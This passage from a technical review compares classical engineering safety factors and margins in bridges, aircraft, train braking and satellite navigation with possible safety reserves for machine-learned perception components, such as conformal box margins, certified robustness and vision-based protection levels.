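Researchers also disagree about which features of an accident should count. *EPSM* (2025) scores a missed object by how necessary it was to detect and how severe a collision would be. Kaul and colleagues' braking score ignores the type of object, so a pedestrian and a lorry at the same distance and speed get the same score. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises existing measures for neglecting how vulnerable pedestrians and cyclists are and how unpredictably they move.

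According to RSSB's *Evaluating Safety through Fatalities Weighted Injuries* (2021), the British rail industry revised its official injury categories and weights in January 2021, mainly to match the current rules for reporting injuries. Such a revision can change a railway's measured harm even if the number of people hurt stays the same.

Tagiew avoids setting a weight by separately measuring the distance at which a detector has found a given share of obstacles and its number of false alarms per hour. False alarms are disruptive on a railway because many trains can't release the emergency brake until they have stopped. Plotting both measures shows how each detector performs, but a railway still has to choose between one that finds obstacles earlier and one that causes fewer unnecessary stops.

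Choosing between two detectors may not require an exact weight for a death relative to a needless stop. Suppose that over the same period one detector would miss ten people and cause 100 needless stops, while another would miss five people and cause 600, and that each miss kills one person. The second detector saves five lives but causes 500 more stops, so it is better if a death is worse than 100 needless stops.

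On the British scale of 2015, which detector is better depends on how badly the stops hurt passengers. If each stop gives five passengers an injury too slight to report, 200 stops count as one death and the second detector is better. If the injuries are just serious enough to report, 40 stops count as one death and the first is better.

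## What is a safety reserve in classical engineering?

Estimates of probability and harm cover only the dangers that engineers have thought of and can measure. To protect against the rest, they add a safety reserve by making a structure stronger than it should need to be, or by leaving a vehicle more room than it should need to stop.

### A ratio or a difference

Suppose a footbridge never carries more than 20 tonnes and would collapse at 40. Its safety factor is 40/20 = 2, and its safety margin is 40 − 20 = 20 tonnes. A road bridge that carries up to 200 tonnes and would collapse at 220 has the same margin, but its factor is only 1.1.

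The two measures guard against different mistakes. If real loads turn out 15% higher than expected, the footbridge stands under 23 tonnes, but the road bridge collapses under 230 tonnes. If 15 tonnes of unexpected snow settle on each bridge, both stand.

*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) traces the term "safety factor" to an engineering manual of 1858. In the 1860s, the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension. Engineers often use a separate factor for each way a structure can fail, for example one for bending out of shape and another for metal fatigue. Margins are more natural than factors for distances, such as the gap controllers keep between aircraft in flight.

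Reserves are only one way to make a machine safer. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the literature and sorted them into four groups. A level crossing can illustrate all four:

| Group | At a level crossing |
|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Replace the crossing with a bridge, so that cars and trains never meet |
| Safety reserves | Close the barriers earlier than the fastest train requires |
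| Safe fail | Build barriers that fall shut if the power goes off |
| Procedural safeguards | Train the staff and inspect the barriers regularly |

### What the reserve is for

By Hansson's account, structural engineers use safety factors to compensate for five sources of failure. The examples here are for a bridge:

| Source of failure | Example | Can engineers estimate its probability? |
|---|---|---|
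| Higher loads than expected | A queue of unusually heavy lorries | Often, except for extreme loads |
| Weaker material than expected | A poor batch of steel | Often, except for extreme weakness |
| Wrong theory of how the structure fails | A formula that ignores twisting in the wind | Not in any dependable way |
| Unknown causes of failure | A kind of corrosion nobody has seen before | Not in any dependable way |
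| Human error | A slip in the design calculations | Not in any dependable way |

Even for loads and materials, the probabilities of extreme values are hard to estimate. Hansson notes that test data often cannot show whether a material's strength follows a gamma or a lognormal distribution, two similar bell-shaped curves. Suppose steel bars have an average strength of 100 kilonewtons and a standard deviation of 10. Under both distributions, about 16% of the bars have a strength below 90. But about three bars in ten billion fall below 50 under the gamma distribution, compared with about three in a trillion under the lognormal. The estimated chance of such a weak bar therefore differs by a factor of more than 100 between two distributions that test data often cannot distinguish.

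The last three sources are errors in what the engineers believe or do. Hansson points out that it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong. A reserve can still help, because extra strength is useful whether the trouble comes from heavy lorries or a bad formula. However, a factor of 2 covers a mistake that overstates the bridge's strength by half, but not a misplaced decimal point.

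### Should probabilities replace safety factors?

The case for replacing safety factors starts from the fact that they do not measure how likely a failure is. Two structures with an average load of 100 tonnes and an average strength of 200 tonnes both have a safety factor of 2, but their loads and strengths may vary by different amounts. If the standard deviations of load and strength are 10% of their averages in the first structure and 20% in the second, and both quantities are independent and normally distributed, the chance that the load exceeds the strength is about 4 in a million for the first structure and 1.3 in 100 for the second.

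*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* treats the safety factor, the ratio of strength to load, as a statistical distribution. On this view, a single value of the factor means little, and engineers should use the probability of failure instead. They can also use probabilities to compare a weak beam with an unreliable pump, which they can't do if each has only its own safety factor.

Defenders of safety factors reply that the calculated probability leaves out too much. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. According to a risk analysis, the chance of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong, with disastrous results. The same reasoning supports safety factors, although lifeboats are a separate barrier. Muller and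 Schmid (1978), two US Air Force engineers, expected that airframes would continue to need some safety factor because it covers so many contingencies.

This is a good argument for having a reserve, but it does not determine how large the reserve should be. The possibility of a mistake would justify a second set of lifeboats as easily as the first. In *Safety Factors*, Hansson acknowledges that unused capacity has disadvantages and compares the reserves engineers choose with those found in nature. For example, a tree with a thick trunk survives storms, but taller, thinner neighbours may shade it.

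Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that the two approaches complement each other. Probabilistic analysis is particularly useful for setting priorities and for judging how much a safety measure helps. In most applications, however, uncertainty prevents it from giving an objective probability of failure, and safety factors are indispensable for dangers that cannot be given a meaningful probability. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, holds that a Bayesian analysis should in principle be able to cover every uncertainty, but observes that engineers still use other safety concepts alongside it.

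Many building codes already combine the two through partial safety factors, which Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, describe. Engineers first pick a cautious value for each quantity, typically a load that only 5% of loads exceed and a strength that 95% of specimens exceed. They then multiply the load by one factor and divide the strength by another. With invented factors of 1.3 and 1.1, the two structures give:

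| | Load after its factor | Strength after its factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less variable structure | 116 × 1.3 ≈ 151 | 167 / 1.1 ≈ 152 | Just passes |
| More variable structure | 133 × 1.3 ≈ 173 | 134 / 1.1 ≈ 122 | Fails |

A single factor of 2 would not show the difference between these structures. Engineers can also choose the partial factors to meet a probability target. *Reliability-based partial factors for flood defenses* (Jongejan, Diermanse and colleagues, 2020) describes this for Dutch flood defences. Dutch law has set maximum probabilities of flooding for these defences since 2017.

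### Aircraft structures: a fixed factor

The simplest of three working examples is the strength of an aircraft. Engineers first determine the limit load, the highest load they expect in service. *Factor of safety*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires them to multiply this by 1.5 to get the ultimate load, unless another rule specifies otherwise. The structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent deformation and the ultimate load without breaking.

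Suppose an airliner weighs 60 tonnes, and in the most violent manoeuvre expected its wings must support 2.5 times its weight:

limit load = 60 × 2.5 = 150 tonnes,

ultimate load = 150 × 1.5 = 225 tonnes.

The margin is 75 tonnes. The rule, whose wording has not changed since 1970, attaches no probability to it. Engineers did not always separate the two loads. *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft* (Modlin and Zipay, 2014) reports that designers in the 1920s and early 1930s worked directly with ultimate conditions for three flight attitudes, including pulling out of a dive, and did not consider whether the airframe would bend permanently.

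The factor varies. NASA engineers Zipay, Modlin and Larsen report in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* that various spacecraft have used 1.4. For small aeroplanes, the federal code (eCFR) requires a larger reserve where engineers know less about a part. It adds a special factor for parts whose strength is uncertain, parts likely to deteriorate before replacement, and parts that vary because of how they are made or inspected.

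Regulators sometimes consider probability when they set strength requirements. On some aircraft, computers help limit the loads on the wings, so a computer failure can expose the structure to higher loads. In the FAA's *Airworthiness standards* for the Boeing 737-900ER, the strength required after such a failure depends on how probable the failure is.

### Train brakes: a factor with a confidence level

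Under the European Train Control System (ETCS), a computer on the train continually works out how much distance the train needs to stop. If the driver brakes too late, the computer applies the emergency brake. It cannot assume that the brakes will work as well as they do on an average day, so it uses a lower, "guaranteed" deceleration. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) gives the formula for trains with a fixed set of coaches:

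guaranteed deceleration = nominal deceleration × K_dry × [K_wet + w × (1 − K_wet)].

K_dry allows for variation on dry rails, such as differences between brake pads or a broken component. Its value depends on a confidence level. At a level of 99.9999999%, the deceleration should fall below the nominal deceleration multiplied by K_dry in at most one in a billion emergency stops on dry rails. Engineers can find K_dry by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for the condition of each component and calculates the resulting deceleration. A train with many independent brakes needs less reserve than a train with few, because losing one brake removes a smaller share of its braking force.

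K_wet accounts for slippery rails. The physics of braking on wet rails is too hard to model well, so engineers take K_wet from field tests on rails with reduced grip. The weight w runs from 0, which applies the whole wet-rail reduction, to 1, which removes it.

The agency's example of a high-speed train has a K_wet of 0.893 and a w of 0. With round figures of 1.0 m/s² for the nominal deceleration and 0.8 for K_dry, the guaranteed deceleration is

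1.0 × 0.8 × 0.893 ≈ 0.714 m/s².

On level track, a train travelling at 300 kilometres per hour would need about 3,470 metres to stop at the nominal rate and 4,860 metres at the guaranteed rate. The reserve is a factor of 1.4, or a margin of about 1,390 metres. The computer also allows for factors such as slopes, errors in measuring speed, and the time the brakes take to build up force. In the agency's example, on a downhill slope, the driver receives the first indication to brake 7,513 metres before the stopping point. That distance includes 1,083 metres to give the driver 13 seconds to react.

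The formula also divides responsibility. The train operator supplies K_dry and K_wet, and the track manager chooses the confidence level and w. The agency fixes the conditions for measuring the nominal deceleration, because some countries tended to include a hidden margin in that figure already. Otherwise, two cautious engineers could each add a reserve without knowing about the other's.

The agency warns against confusing the confidence level with the European target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, which looks similar. The target limits how often the computer fails to command the brakes when it should, while the confidence level describes how well the brakes respond in a single stop. The confidence level comes from simulation rather than from a billion observed emergency stops, so it depends on the simulation's assumptions, including those about extreme values and about brakes failing independently.

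A larger reserve also means longer gaps between trains, and so fewer trains on the line. Marek and Bartholomeus (2024) led a workshop, *How can ETCS braking curves be adapted to a more realistic behaviour*, on bringing the curves closer to how trains really brake. The calculation method alone can change the distance considerably. For trains whose coaches change from trip to trip, the computer estimates braking performance from a single percentage that someone enters before departure. In the agency's example of a three-coach train at 160 kilometres per hour, this estimate gives a total distance of 2,464 metres, compared with 2,107 metres when the computer has the train's own braking data.

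### Satellite navigation: a reserve that changes by the second

A pilot descending through cloud on satellite guidance needs to know how wrong the displayed position might be. The receiver cannot measure its own error, so it calculates a protection level, a distance that the error should almost never exceed. It then compares that distance with the alert limit, the largest error the approach can tolerate.

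*Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)* explains the calculation for the American system, WAAS. Ground stations at precisely known positions check the satellites' signals and broadcast corrections, together with cautious estimates of the errors that remain. For each satellite i, the receiver combines four kinds of error:

σᵢ² = σ²(satellite) + σ²(ionosphere) + σ²(lower atmosphere) + σ²(receiver).

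From these values and the satellites' positions in the sky, it calculates a standard deviation for the aircraft's height, σ_V. The vertical protection level is

VPL = 5.33 × σ_V.

*The SBAS Integrity Concept Standardised by ICAO* (Roturier, Chatre and Ventura-Traveset, 2006) explains where the 5.33 comes from. The standard allows a probability of 10⁻⁷ that the vertical error exceeds the protection level without warning during an approach. Errors change slowly, so the standard's designers assume that readings are independent only if they are at least 360 seconds apart. A 150-second approach therefore counts as one reading. A normally distributed value has a probability of 10⁻⁷ of lying more than 5.33 standard deviations from the mean, in either direction.

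If σ_V is 4 metres, the protection level is 21.3 metres. This is within the 50-metre limit for an approach down to 250 feet above the ground, but exceeds the 20-metre limit for a more demanding approach. If σ_V rises to 10 metres, the protection level becomes 53.3 metres and the pilot may not fly either approach.

Large errors are more common than a normal curve predicts, especially when the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere, is disturbed. On one quiet day, the ionosphere delayed signals by the equivalent of about 8 metres almost everywhere in the measured area, but a day later the delay ranged from nearly zero to more than 20 metres. The international panel that wrote the standard found no general way to allow for such errors and left each system's designers to show that their estimates are cautious enough.

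WAAS uses inflated values of σ and a set of monitors. If the measurements stop fitting the model of the ionosphere, a "storm detector" raises the error estimates so far that the most demanding approaches become unavailable. Other monitors check for faulty satellites, including one that broadcast an orbit wrong enough to cause errors of over 400 metres, which multiplying a normal σ by 5.33 would not have covered. Over North America, ionospheric disturbances make vertical guidance unavailable for less than 0.5% of the time it would otherwise be available.

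Engineers can check the protection level by placing a receiver at a known position and comparing the level with the actual error. But a month of readings 360 seconds apart gives only about 7,400 independent samples. Even if the error never exceeded the protection level in those samples, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence only that it exceeds the level in fewer than 1 in 2,500 samples, which is far short of one in ten million.

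### When is a reserve meaningful?

All three reserves compare a demand with a capacity:

| | Demand | Capacity | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | Highest load expected in service | Load at which the wing breaks | Tonnes |
| Train | Distance needed to stop at the nominal deceleration | Distance allowed for stopping | Metres |
| Satellite navigation | Error in the position | Error that the approach can tolerate | Metres |

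Engineers can divide capacity by demand, or subtract demand from capacity, only if they can measure or bound the demand and measure the capacity on the same scale. This is easy for a wing, which they can load until it breaks, but much harder for a model that processes images.

Adding reserve must also always increase safety. Clausen and Cantwell call this the monotonicity assumption and find it in toxicology, where regulators often divide a dose that harmed no animals by 100 to get a safe dose for people. The method works if a smaller dose is never more dangerous than a larger one. It would work poorly for vitamin A, which is poisonous in excess but can cause blindness if people get too little. Similarly, a thicker wing is stronger but also heavier, which increases the load it has to carry, so engineers have to recalculate the demand whenever they add capacity.

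Finally, engineers have to use experience to justify the size of the reserve, because they cannot calculate it from dangers whose probability is unknown. Clausen and Cantwell observe that engineers choose safety factors partly because they "work", and that this impression may rest on little information. A long record of sound wings shows that a factor of 1.5, together with inspections and controls on materials, has been enough, but not whether 1.4 would also have been enough or whether 1.5 suits a new material that weakens in an unfamiliar way.

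## What could serve as a safety reserve for a learned model?

Engineers can load a wing until it breaks, but an image-processing model has no equivalent breaking load. Delseny and colleagues suggest that engineers could express a safety factor or margin for such a model by linking the harm function to severity, but the paper does not define that factor or margin.

One simple way to fill it in is to calculate a factor for each severity class:

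safety factor = highest acceptable probability / estimated probability.

For the two invented braking systems from the discussion of harm, the factor is 10⁻⁵ / (8 × 10⁻⁶) = 1.25 for System A's needless braking and 10⁻⁹ / (5 × 10⁻⁹) = 0.2 for System B's fatal failure. System B's fatal failure would have to become five times less likely before the system had any reserve, even though its expected harm is lower than System A's.

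These factors are only as good as the estimated probabilities. If nobody tested a detector in snow, it may fail there often enough to cancel a factor of 10 in the calculation. A better reserve would still protect people when the estimate is wrong. Four candidates meet, to different degrees, the conditions that make a reserve meaningful for wings and brakes.

### The worst case among unknown conditions

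Varshney writes θ for whatever engineers do not know about the conditions in service. R(h, θ) is the statistical risk of model h under those conditions, and R*(θ) is the risk of the best model anyone could have chosen if they had known θ. Engineers then look for a model that keeps one of these quantities small:

worst ratio = max over θ of R(h, θ) / R*(θ),

worst difference = max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)].

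He presents the ratio as a counterpart of the safety factor and the difference as a counterpart of the safety margin. θ can stand for the weather, mistakes in the training labels, or the particular cases a rarely used model is applied to. He argues that if doctors will use a diagnostic model on only a handful of patients, its maximum error matters more than its average error.

Suppose θ can be one of three kinds of weather, and engineers are choosing between two obstacle detectors with these invented miss rates:

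| Weather | Best possible detector | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.015% |
| Rain at dusk | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1% |
| Thick fog | 20% | 22% | 26% |
| **Worst ratio** | | **4** | **2** |
| **Worst difference** | | **2 points** | **6 points** |

Detector B is better by the ratio but Detector A is better by the difference, so engineers have to decide which measure matters before they can choose between the detectors.

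An advantage of both measures is that they don't require knowing how common each kind of weather is. As long as a detector can tell the weather from the image, the best detector for a mixture of weather is also the best in each kind of weather. Detector B will then miss at most twice as many obstacles as the best possible detector, whether the line runs through a desert or a rainforest.

But "twice the best possible" may be far from safe. In fog, Detector A has its best ratio in the table, 1.1, yet it misses more than one obstacle in five. The comparison also requires R*, the Bayes risk under each set of conditions, which nobody knows in practice. Engineers could use the best existing detector instead, but then a competitor's improvement would shrink their reserve even if their own product stayed the same. Neither measure protects against snow, because snow is not in the table.

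Much of this improves if engineers use a tolerable risk instead of the best possible one, as the severity-based factor does. With a limit of 1% in every kind of weather, Detector A has a factor of 25 in clear weather, 1.25 in rain at dusk and 0.045 in fog. The railway can see from the last factor that it must not rely on Detector A in fog. If it excludes fog, the smallest factor is 1.25 for Detector A and 1 for Detector B. This is closer to a classical safety factor, though it still covers only the listed conditions.

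Varshney and Alemzadeh describe another ratio, between the risk of harm to members of a protected group and the risk to everyone else, which should be at most 5/4. Engineers can measure both risks, for example by testing how often a detector misses people in wheelchairs and people on foot. However, the printed formula is flawed because it adds up the harm in each group without dividing by the group's size. If 1% of the people on a line use wheelchairs, each of them could face almost 124 times the risk of everyone else before the ratio reached 5/4. Dividing by group size would correct this, but two groups that face the same high risk would still meet the limit.

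### A lower error rate than necessary

Pai's sign detector already has a reserve that engineers can quantify. Pai requires the network to miss at most 10% of the images that show a sign, although a miss rate of 12.4% would just meet the safety objective. The margin is 2.4 percentage points, or a factor of 1.24.

The factor is much larger when engineers calculate it per sign than per image. If errors are independent, the component misses a quarter as many signs as its objective allows, so the factor is 4. Both figures describe the same reserve, but someone told only "a factor of 4" might not realise that missing 25% more images would use it all up.

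Measurement error can use up much of the safety reserve. Pai's test allows an error of 1.2 percentage points, so a network with a measured miss rate of exactly 10% might actually miss 11.2% of images. At that rate, the component would fail to confirm about 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ of signs, which leaves a reserve factor of only 1.9.

*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* proposes a similar reserve for hazard analysis. Engineers would enter an upper bound on the model's error instead of the error probability, so for this network they would use 11.2% instead of 10%. This is sensible, but the reserve shrinks as the test grows. With 100 times as many images, Hoeffding's inequality would reduce the tolerance from 1.2 percentage points to 0.12. That is appropriate for sampling error, but even more than two million images from a dry summer would not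 show how often the network fails in snow.

Correlation between images is a bigger threat. In the earlier example of poor light, the network missed images six times as often on a fifth of approaches. If engineers keep that pattern and lower both miss rates until the component meets its objective, the network may miss only 5.3% of images overall:

| How errors occur | Highest image miss rate that meets the objective | Factor below 12.4% |
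|---|---|---|
| Independently | 12.4% | 1 |
| Six times as often in poor light | 5.3% | 2.3 |
| In the worst possible pattern | 0.012% | About 1,060 |

A factor of 1.24 is too small for the poor-light pattern, which is not extreme. Pai does not measure how strongly successive images are correlated, so nobody can tell from his analysis what factor would be enough.

Engineers can avoid this problem by applying the reserve to the miss rate per sign and testing on whole approaches, but this requires more testing. To show with 95% confidence that the component misses at most 5 × 10⁻⁵ of signs, they would need about 60,000 approaches without a miss, compared with 15,000 for the objective itself. They would also have to check that the miss rate did not fall only because the detector reports signs more readily, since extra false alarms can cause harm.

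Pai suggests, as future work, that engineers divide the tolerable error between failures on abnormal or slightly altered images and failures on ordinary images outside the network's training data. To set the first share, they need a measure of how much alteration a model can withstand.

### A distance within which the answer cannot change

Delseny and colleagues describe robustness as a zone around a component's normal working conditions in which it still delivers its service. A certified distance r is one way to measure the width of that zone. It comes with a mathematical proof that the model gives the same answer for every image within r of a particular image. For their certificate, Levy and Perl instead estimate the chance of a changed answer from a sample of altered images.

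To define distance, treat an image as a list of brightness values from 0 to 1. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values. Now suppose engineers can prove that no output score changes by more than K for each unit of distance. If the winning answer leads the runner-up by m, then the answer cannot change within

r = m / (2K).

Over that distance, the leading score can fall by at most m/2 and the other can rise by at most m/2, so the two can become equal but their order can't reverse. If "sign" scores 3.0, "no sign" scores 1.0 and K is 2, the certified distance is 0.5. The calculation doesn't need the true label, so a system can repeat it for every new image in service. Finding a good value of K is harder. Engineers can bound each layer of the network and multiply the bounds, but the product is usually so large that r is far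 smaller than it needs to be.

A certified distance is a proper reserve against camera noise. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 brightness values. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 in each value moves the image by about 0.001 × √196,608 ≈ 0.44. A certified distance of 0.9 would therefore give a safety factor of about 2.

Changes in the scene are another matter:

| Change to the image | Distance |
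|---|---|
| Camera noise of 0.1% of the brightness range | 0.44 |
| A distant person, 10 by 20 pixels, disappears (each value changes by 0.5) | 12 |
| A cloud makes every value 0.1 darker | 44 |

Measured in pixel distance, the cloud changes the image more than three times as much as the person's disappearance does, although only the disappearance should change the detector's answer. No correct detector can have a certified distance of 44 around the image with the person, because an image only 12 away requires the opposite answer. Pixel distance therefore cannot serve as a general measure of real-world change, even with better mathematics.

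Engineers can instead certify a model against a described change, such as any uniform darkening up to 0.1, and then compare that limit with the darkening they measure on the line. But each proof covers only the described change, and fog or a new type of jacket is much harder to describe than a change in brightness.

A certificate also shows only that an answer is stable, so engineers may be able to certify a detector's answer even when it has missed a man in front of a low sun. A detector that reports "clear" for every image has an unlimited certified distance but is useless, so a larger certified distance does not always mean more safety.

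### Margins around a detected object

A margin on the model's output allows for errors. Detectors usually mark an object with a rectangular box, and if the box cuts off part of a railway signal, the next stage may misread the signal. Engineers can enlarge every box and use conformal prediction to calculate by how much.

For a target of 90%, the method works as follows:

1. Set aside labelled images that played no part in training, and run the finished detector on them.
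2. Match each signal with a predicted box that overlaps it sufficiently. Suppose this gives 999 matched signals.
3. For each signal, record how far it sticks out beyond each side of its box. The number is negative if the box has room to spare on that side.
4. Sort the 999 numbers for each side from lowest to highest and take the 975th.
5. In service, move each side of every predicted box outwards by that amount.

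If the next detected signal comes from the same source as the other 999, its overshoot is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 97.5% chance of being no larger than the 975th number, which is why that number is used. Each of the four sides fails at most 2.5% of the time, so at least 90% of detected signals should lie completely inside their boxes. The argument works for any detector, even a badly trained one.

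Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, tried this on images from 25 videos of French railway lines. Before the correction, only 10.6% of detected signals lay completely inside their boxes. Adding a fixed number of pixels to each side raised this to 92.1%, and adding a fraction of the box's width or height raised it to 89.4%. In the second version, the margins were 22% of the width on the left, 21% on the right, 37% of the height at the top and 21% at the bottom. The area of a box grew by a factor of

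(1 + 0.22 + 0.21) × (1 + 0.37 + 0.21) ≈ 2.26.

Allowing each side its own 2.5% failure rate makes the margins slightly larger than necessary, because several sides often fail on the same signal. In *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) instead recorded only the largest overshoot for each signal and used one margin for all four sides. On a larger set of 3,414 images, this reduced the average enlargement in length for one detector, DiffusionDet, from a factor of 1.88 to 1.53, while 92% of detected signals still lay inside their boxes.

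### Signals without a box

These percentages count only the signals that the detector found. If it finds 80% of signals and encloses 90% of those, only 72% of all signals end up inside a box. Andéol and colleagues therefore also tested requirements that count every signal in an image. With fixed pixel margins, two of their detectors needed these average enlargements:

| Requirement | YOLOv5m, with extra training on railway images | DiffusionDet, without extra training |
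|---|---|---|
| 90% of detected signals completely inside their boxes | 1.33 | 1.53 |
| On average, 90% of the area of an image's signals inside boxes | 12.3 | 1.56 |
| On average, 90% of an image's signals completely inside boxes | 13.1 | 3.2 |
| In 90% of images, at least 75% of signals completely inside boxes | 26.0 | 9.8 |

YOLOv5m needs the smallest margin in the first row because it draws few boxes and places them well. It needs very large margins in the other rows because its boxes must stretch across the image to cover signals it missed. A small margin can therefore indicate a detector that misses many signals. For two other detectors without extra training, no margin met the last three requirements because they drew no boxes in too many images. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) addresses this by choosing the confidence cut-off for accepting a box before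 setting the other margins, and proves that the expected loss stays below a chosen limit.

Larger boxes are not always safer either. A box 26 times as wide as it should be may also include the signal for the neighbouring track. Andéol and colleagues call the boxes produced under the strictest requirement unusable in practice.

The 90% is also an average over all situations. Suppose nine tenths of signals appear in daylight, where the enlarged boxes contain 95% of them, and a tenth appear at night, where the boxes contain 45%. The overall figure is

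0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90,

so the guarantee holds exactly while the system fails on more than half of the signals at night. Andéol and colleagues warn that a method can fail badly on difficult images and make up for it on others. Engineers can calculate a separate margin for night images, but first they have to recognise that night is a problem and collect enough signals in the dark.

With a single margin for all sides, the method needs at least 1/α − 1 matched signals to guarantee a failure rate of α, because with fewer the required place in the ranking does not exist. Nine signals are enough for a rate of 10%, but 10⁻⁴ requires 9,999 and 10⁻⁹ requires about a billion. Andéol and colleagues think conformal prediction alone is unlikely to reach a low enough risk.

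### From pixels to metres

Aircraft that land by camera also depend on a good bounding box. One model draws a box around the runway, a second looks for the runway's corners inside the box, and a calculation turns the corners into the aircraft's position. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, point out that the position becomes unreliable if fewer than three corners are visible. Adding a margin to the box helps keep the corners inside it, but too large a margin makes them harder to locate accurately.

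The two runway detectors scored about 97% and 98% on average precision, but only about 1% when a box also had to contain the whole runway. Adding conformal margins to the boxes raised the stricter score to between 53% and 57%. The margins averaged 7 to 12 pixels, and the enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 74% to 77% of cases. This exceeded the 70% target, but that target is far below what a landing system would need.

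Measuring error in pixels is little help in judging danger, since a pilot needs to know how many metres the position might be wrong by. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) converts uncertainty about the corners into uncertainty about the aircraft's estimated position. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) uses a check from satellite navigation to reject faulty outputs. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, add a protection level that should hold even when the check misses a fault.

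The system first finds the position and orientation that best fit the predicted corners. It then works out where the corners should appear from that position, and rejects the result if they lie too far from where the network placed them. If the result passes, the protection level for one direction, such as height, is

PL = g × λ + k × σ.

The term k × σ covers ordinary noise, where σ is the standard deviation of the height estimate and k depends on the permitted risk. The term g × λ covers an undetected fault, where λ is the largest mismatch that the check might miss with the permitted probability and g is the largest shift in the height estimate that a faulty corner can cause per unit of mismatch.

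With invented values of 0.5 metres for σ, 5.45 for k, 0.4 metres for g and 9 for λ, the protection level is 3.6 + 2.7 = 6.3 metres. If the landing can tolerate an error of 10 metres, the factor is about 1.6 and the margin is 3.7 metres. Both terms grow in proportion to the uncertainty in the corners. If haze doubles that uncertainty, the protection level rises to 12.7 metres, which exceeds the 10-metre tolerance, and the crew must rely on other instruments.

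This is the closest candidate to a classical reserve, because the demand and the capacity are both in metres. Bruvik and colleagues note that other researchers have certified similar systems mathematically but have not connected the result to the largest error the operation can tolerate.

The weak point is the assumption that the network fails on each runway corner independently and with the same probability. Bruvik and colleagues assume this because there are no failure statistics for networks that locate runway corners, whereas satellite operators have long records of how often satellites fail. Four corners provide eight coordinates, and the system uses six to determine position and orientation. The other two are left for cross-checking, which is enough to cover a fault in one corner but not faults in two.

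If each corner is faulty in one image in 1,000 and the faults are independent, two or more corners will be faulty in about six images in a million. That alone is 60 times the 10⁻⁷ risk permitted in satellite guidance. Each corner's fault rate would have to be below about one in 7,700 for the calculation to produce a protection level. Independence is also doubtful, since a network that mistakes the edge of the runway will misplace two corners at once. If it picks out a parallel runway of the same size, all four corners will fit together and the check will not detect the error.

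Extra landmarks would let the system cover more simultaneous faults, but the protection level would still depend on the network's estimate of its uncertainty. If that estimate is half the true uncertainty, the protection level will be half what it should be, and the aircraft may continue an approach it should abandon.

### How the candidates compare

| Reserve | Can engineers measure or bound the demand? | Can they measure the capacity on the same scale? | Is more always safer? | Does experience justify a size? |
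|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case relative to the best model | Only in listed conditions | No, because the best possible risk is unknown | No, the best model may be unsafe | No |
| Lower error rate | Yes, if the test matches service | Yes, from the safety objective | Yes, if other errors do not increase | No, and correlation may consume it |
| Certified input distance | For camera noise, but rarely for changes in the scene | Yes, though often pessimistically | No, a constant answer has unlimited distance | No |
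| Margin on the output | For ordinary errors, but not for missing outputs or unfamiliar faults | Yes, where the task sets a limit, such as 10 metres | Only up to a point for boxes; yes for a position limit | For satellites, but not for networks |

The output margin is the best choice for a system that measures a position, and a lower error rate is best for one that has to notice a sign or a person. Neither protects as broadly as extra steel does in a structure, because a learned model has no single quantity that all its failures depend on. Enlarging the predicted box does not help when the detector misses a signal entirely, and lowering the average error rate may not reduce errors in snow.

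Designers could therefore combine several reserves, including one in the operating limits. If tests show that a detector works down to a visibility of two kilometres, the railway might allow its use only above four. This would give a safety factor of 2 in a quantity that engineers can measure on the line. It would protect against a poor forecast or a badly calibrated visibility sensor, but not against the detector missing a man in an unfamiliar jacket on a clear day.

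## Can the rest of the system compensate for an unreliable learned component?

A learned component can exceed its limit by a factor of a thousand and still be part of a safe system if something else catches its failures. Delseny and colleagues distinguish three cases, according to how the model's failure rate compares with the acceptable one:

| Model's failure rate | What engineers should do |
|---|---|
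| Far above the acceptable rate | Add a protection that does not depend on the model and filters out its errors, because stricter development cannot close the gap |
| About the same | Control the model's errors and ordinary engineering mistakes together, and keep the total within the limit |
| Far below | Follow the existing standards, because ordinary engineering mistakes are now the larger danger |

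The same model can belong in any row, depending on the limit. A detector that misses one obstacle in 10,000 is far better than a limit of one in 100 requires, just meets a limit of one in 10,000, and fails 80 times too often for the limit of one in 800,000 that a single freight-train detector would need. Engineers have to know the failure rate to choose a row. Tests cannot demonstrate very low rates, so when the limit is very strict, engineers will usually have to assume that the component's failure rate is far above it.

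### Two channels instead of one

The obvious protection is a second detector. Suppose two detectors each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and the train brakes if either reports something. If they fail independently, both miss the same obstacle with a probability of

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶.

If the detectors fail independently, redundancy also reduces the testing needed. Engineers would need about 3 million obstacles without a miss to demonstrate a rate of one in a million directly, but only about 3,700 for each detector to show that it misses at most one in 1,000. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) works through this argument for self-driving cars and then examines the assumption of independence.

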